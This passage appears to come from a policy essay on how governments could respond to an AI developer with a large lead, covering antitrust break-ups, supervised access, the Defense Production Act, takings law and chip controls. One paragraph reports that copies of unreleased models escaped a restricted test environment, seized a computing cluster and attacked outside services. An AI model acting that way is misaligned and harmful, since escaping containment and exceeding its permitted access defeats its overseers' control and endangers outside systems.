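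Each additional company that holds a model's weights makes a leak more likely, a risk that *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) raises even about sharing between friendly governments. Suppose, for illustration, that each company has a 5% chance of losing the weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one loss is then 5% with one holder and about 40% with ten. A government that licensed the leader's model to nine rivals to reduce its dependence on one company would therefore make theft much more likely.

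This matters most for a model that can find software flaws or help design a biological weapon. Current proposals are mostly meant to keep such abilities from spreading. IFP, for example, wants the FTC and the Justice Department to help American developers stop foreign rivals from copying their models through distillation. Those agencies would normally be responsible for forcing a dominant firm to share.

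*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues, to the contrary, that restricting access can push people towards less transparent systems, some of them abroad. This is a good argument about ordinary models, which have substitutes. It is weaker for a model with a dangerous ability that users can't get elsewhere. But if rivals are only a few months behind, secrecy delays the spread of that ability by only a few months. That may be long enough to fix the software flaws a model has found, but probably not to prepare for a new biological threat.

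### Supervised access

The government could instead require the leading firm to let others use its model without giving them the weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for international AI institutions, describes two ways to do this. Users could send requests to a central system, or a licensed organisation in each country could hold the weights and run the model for users there. In the second case, inspectors would have to stop the licensed organisations from copying the model or retraining it to do dangerous things, similar to how nuclear inspectors check that plants don't divert their fuel.

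A rival would need only remote access to use the leader's automated researchers, and officials could cut off any user who misused them. However, the leader could learn what its rivals were working on by reading their requests, so an independent operator might have to run the servers. The rivals would also learn from the model's answers and could use them to train their own models, so supervised access would slow the spread of the technology but not stop it.

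A reluctant leader could also obey the order but give rivals slow service or a weaker version of the model. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), an essay on AI and antitrust, argues that if access to models becomes a bottleneck, developers that shut out competitors will often do so in ways like these, as well as through pricing. An inspector could check by comparing how the leader's internal and external systems handle the same tasks. The order would also have to specify how much compute rivals could use, because access to even a highly capable automated researcher is worth little with only an hour of chip time a week.

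### Where to split an AI developer

In the Bell case, competitors needed the local lines, so the government put those lines under separate ownership. The closest equivalent in AI is a model that other companies build their products on. A developer might offer generous access at first and tighten the terms once its customers depended on it. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* gives a small example of this power. Programmers at xAI reportedly used Anthropic's Claude through the coding tool Cursor until Anthropic cut them off.

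Monopoly law might cover a developer's refusal to sell its strongest model, but the case would be marginal. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a judgment against a ski company that had ended a profitable joint ticket with a smaller rival. The Court later described that case, in *Trinko*, as near the outer limit of liability. A developer that had never sold its strongest model to anyone would have no such arrangement to end. If it got ahead through better research, the government might find no violation to remedy, however large the lead.

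The easiest separation to describe would split cloud computing from AI development. Google is the obvious target because it designs AI chips, rents out computing power and develops Gemini. An independent cloud company would have less reason to favour Gemini over other customers' models. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expect control of specialised infrastructure to keep the AI industry concentrated. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, recommends more competition among compute providers.

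The law professor Jonathan Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues that the links between cloud companies and independent developers are an efficient division of labour, in which the cloud companies supply money and computing power and the developers build the models. His argument applies better to Amazon's partnership with Anthropic than to Google, which does both jobs itself. Either way, cutting these links would do little to reduce a research lead. OpenAI and Anthropic are already separate companies from their main cloud suppliers, and either could still gain such a lead.

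A court could also separate research from products. The research company would then have some reason to sell its models to everyone, because it would no longer own a chatbot to protect. But it could still keep its best model for its own research if it expected to earn more by waiting. The split would probably slow research, since products supply user data and the revenue that pays for chips.

Another option is to limit how far a developer's internal models can be ahead of the ones it sells. A rule might require a company to offer outsiders any model within three months of starting to use it for research. This would address the gap directly, but it might force the company to release a model as dangerous as Mythos. The company could also keep a slightly different version and argue that the rule didn't cover it. Internal research has no obvious bottleneck to put under separate ownership. The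 model, the researchers and the experiments are all part of one continuous process, and outsiders were never customers of it.

The government could split the research operation itself into two competing companies. In one respect this would be easier than splitting IBM, because each successor could have a complete copy of the weights and code. The court would have to divide only the staff, chips and contracts. With half the chips each, both companies would probably advance more slowly than the original, which would help other rivals catch up. But two companies would then hold the most dangerous model, and they would race each other for the lead.

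*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a mathematical paper that shares its main title with the essay on antitrust, favors rules on conduct over structural separation, which it ranks as a last resort because separation destroys the savings from doing related work in one company. The paper models the sale of access to AI systems, so it has little bearing on a lead that a company keeps for internal use.

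Security officials would have their own objections. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security* warns that break-ups and data-sharing orders could disrupt the oversight of models used in defence. A single point of contact for emergencies, like the one in the AT&T decree, would partly address this objection, but monitoring internal research would be harder at two successor companies than at one.

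### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act (DPA), which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, gives the president broad powers. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates the routine powers from the doubtful ones. The government regularly uses the Act to make companies fill its orders first. The president can also make a company accept a contract and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities", but governments have seldom done either since the Korean War.

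The legal answer depends on whether the government is asking for an existing product. The Act's regulations generally let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The Pentagon could argue that Claude without contractual limits on its use is the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it doesn't sell Claude without those limits. An order to retrain Claude to remove its restrictions would look much more like a demand for a new product. In Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, one expert says no government has used the Act to compel a company to make a product it considers unsafe.

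A secret internal model falls between these examples because it already exists but the company doesn't supply it to anyone. The Act's allocation power might cover it, and the government could at least demand information about it under the part of the Act that Biden used for his 2023 reporting order.

The DPA does not let the president simply take the company, because Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The rest of the Act lapsed for part of autumn 2025. The stopgap funding bill that the House sent to the president extends it only from 30 September to 11 December 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) and ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. Most of these powers will expire on that date unless Congress renews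 the Act.

A House bill would renew the Defense Production Act for five years but limit the president's power to put government orders ahead of a company's other orders. The president could use that power only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. The limit may not restrain a determined president much, since presidents can declare national emergencies themselves.

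### Other powers and their limits

Export controls took Fable 5 off the market in June, but they are less suited to a model that a company uses only internally. Officials could bar foreign employees from using it, which would hurt a developer with many foreign researchers, but the rules would not normally stop American staff from using it in the United States. The rules also generally exempt information that is already public.

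Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can also order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if publishing it would harm national security. The order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it, and the inventor can ask for compensation. An AI developer that keeps its methods as trade secrets and never applies for a patent would not trigger this process.

Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, surveyed existing federal powers in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), including emergency sanctions and a 1934 law that might allow the government to seize or shut down computers. They concluded that, even combined, these powers could not provide a full licensing system for AI and that Congress would have to create one. They thought the government was unlikely to use the 1934 law.

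In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. His lawyers argued that the country could not fight without steel, which is much the same argument a president would make about an AI developer. Within eight weeks of the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had no authority to take the mills, and he returned them.

Even if Congress authorised a takeover, the government would still have to pay for it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that Senator Sanders's plan to take half of the leading AI companies would be unconstitutional without compensation. According to the blog, pressure of the kind Trump used on Intel is also open to legal challenge, but less obviously so. Regulation usually costs the government much less than ownership. A temporary ban on selling a model would probably not count as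 a taking, because the company would keep the model and most of its value.

Free speech law is a bigger obstacle to controlling research than to controlling models. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. In the 1990s courts sided with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, because people can read source code and learn from it. Weights are long lists of numbers that only a computer can use. The Bernstein case is not binding precedent, so the question remains open.

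To justify a rule classifying AI research, the government would need to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. It might be able to show this for a method of breaking widely used encryption, but it would have much more trouble with a general improvement in how models learn, which could be useful for medicine as well as weapons. Officials can avoid part of the problem by putting secrecy terms in government contracts, but this works only for companies that want the contracts.

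### Running the systems without the staff

A government that held the weights could run the existing model fairly easily, because engineers at cloud companies already run AI models for customers. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a state with its own copy no longer depends on the developer's policies or finances. That is true of the model it has, but other companies would keep improving theirs, and jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a leading developer, expects a seized model to fall behind the best commercial ones within three months.

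To keep up, the government would need the researchers too, and it can't make them stay or work hard, even if it replaces the company's directors. In jhallard's imagined takeover, three or four important researchers leave in the first month, other teams lose time reorganising, and investors and customers start to look for alternatives. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer ahead. The story is plausible, though jhallard designed it to show how a takeover could fail. Some researchers would probably stay because they were patriotic or because the government had the most chips.

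Automating research would weaken the staff's bargaining position. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one run by 15 executives and many AI systems looks more like an ordinary defence contractor, and the government has plenty of experience pressuring executives. It could wait until the developer had automated most of its research and take control then, when the developer's lead would also be growing fastest.

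The remaining difficulty would be safety. IFP reports that in July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment, took over a company computing cluster and attacked outside services. OpenAI's engineers had built both the models and the environment, so officials who had just removed those engineers would be in a worse position to prevent a second escape. The models might also refuse some of the government's requests because of their training, and changing that training would require experts.

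### Speed

*The Inference Bottleneck*'s mathematical paper estimates that antitrust cases take five to ten years, which fits the record of the past century. Making new regulations is faster, but still slow compared with AI development. Mark and Scher call federal rulemaking procedures the largest obstacle to a system for approving models before release.

The executive branch has moved much faster, which shows that a government can act quickly enough to influence AI. Reddy notes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government used the voluntary system in the June order to shape the release of two leading models within weeks. The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only.

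The powers a government can use quickly mostly let it block activity. An official can stop a release or a shipment of chips in a day. Making a leading firm share its research takes much longer, because the government has to decide what the firm must share, find suitable recipients, set a price and check that the firm complies. A government in a hurry is therefore likely to restrict the leading firm, even if it would have preferred more competition.

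### The firm's edge over its regulators

AT&T knew more about its network than its regulators did. An AI developer with a large lead could also have better lawyers, analysts and hackers than the government, if its systems could do those jobs. It might predict how officials would respond to a plan before they saw it. IFP lists persuasion among the areas where such a company could gain a significant advantage.

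The government could use other companies' models and demand access to the leader's. It would also need its own experts. IFP recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year. That is small compared with the salaries leading developers pay, so the office would still struggle to compete for staff.

Officials can also learn about the leading firm from its suppliers. According to The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted the government in June to a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. A cloud company can see roughly how much compute a developer is using, and sometimes what for. Suppliers are a less useful source if the developer owns its data centres, or if the supplier has invested in the developer and would lose money by reporting it.

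### Who depends on whom

The government also needs the developer. Lawfare reported that the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude during a six-month transition, even while it was calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. If no other developer could match the leader, officials might be unable to set any date to stop using its service. They would then hesitate to impose a remedy that could interrupt that service, much as the Pentagon did with Bell.

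AI developers also depend on the state, because their research needs physical resources that a state can control. The largest data centres use as much electricity as several hundred thousand homes. They are impossible to hide and hard to move. They need permits, grid connections and a steady supply of new chips from a few manufacturers. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act to allocate so much compute to a government project that nobody else could train a leading model. The government would not need to own any AI company to do this, though lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows it.

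One advantage of controlling chips rather than weights is that a company may keep a copy of weights it returns, which it can't do with a chip. Officials could also vary the pressure on the leading company, for example by delaying some of its chip deliveries and sending those chips to its rivals. In Kwa's model of research, automated researchers gain much less when compute is fixed, so limiting the leader's chips would slow it even if it kept all its secrets.

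Physical control has limits too. Redirecting chip orders takes months or years to have much effect, because the leader keeps the chips it already has. Jhallard estimates that another company could take over an existing data centre in weeks if it had engineers who could use it. The leader might also find ways to do more with less compute, since its automated researchers would be working on that. And if hospitals, banks and the armed forces were using the same data centres, the government could not switch them off without disrupting those services.

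Developers also need the state's protection. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without official help, companies may be unable to keep determined foreign governments from stealing their model weights. The government could therefore bargain with developers as well as threaten them, for example by offering security in exchange for regular inspections of internal models.

### Foreign rivals

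A government that weakens its leading company may help a foreign one. If American officials broke up OpenAI, they would have no power to do the same to DeepSeek. Researchers might move abroad, and foreign customers who had seen Washington withdraw Fable 5 overnight might prefer a Chinese model that they could download and keep. Bell and Xerox also had foreign competitors, such as Canon in copiers, but the government did not consider that competition a military threat.

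This is a stronger argument against slowing the leader than against sharing its technology at home. If two or three American companies had the same automated researchers, the country might advance faster and would be less exposed to one company's mistakes. A court could exclude foreign companies from the licence, as the Google search judgment excludes competitors that threaten national security. The main risk would be theft from the extra companies, so officials would have to enforce strict security before anyone received the weights.

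Export controls on chips give the United States some room to act, because Chinese developers can't easily buy the hardware they need to exploit an American delay. There is less room if Chinese developers can copy the leader's methods or rent chips elsewhere. IFP therefore wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, partly to give the government more time to deal with automated research at home. China could use the same time to improve its own chips, and its government would have even less reason to restrain a Chinese developer that was catching up.
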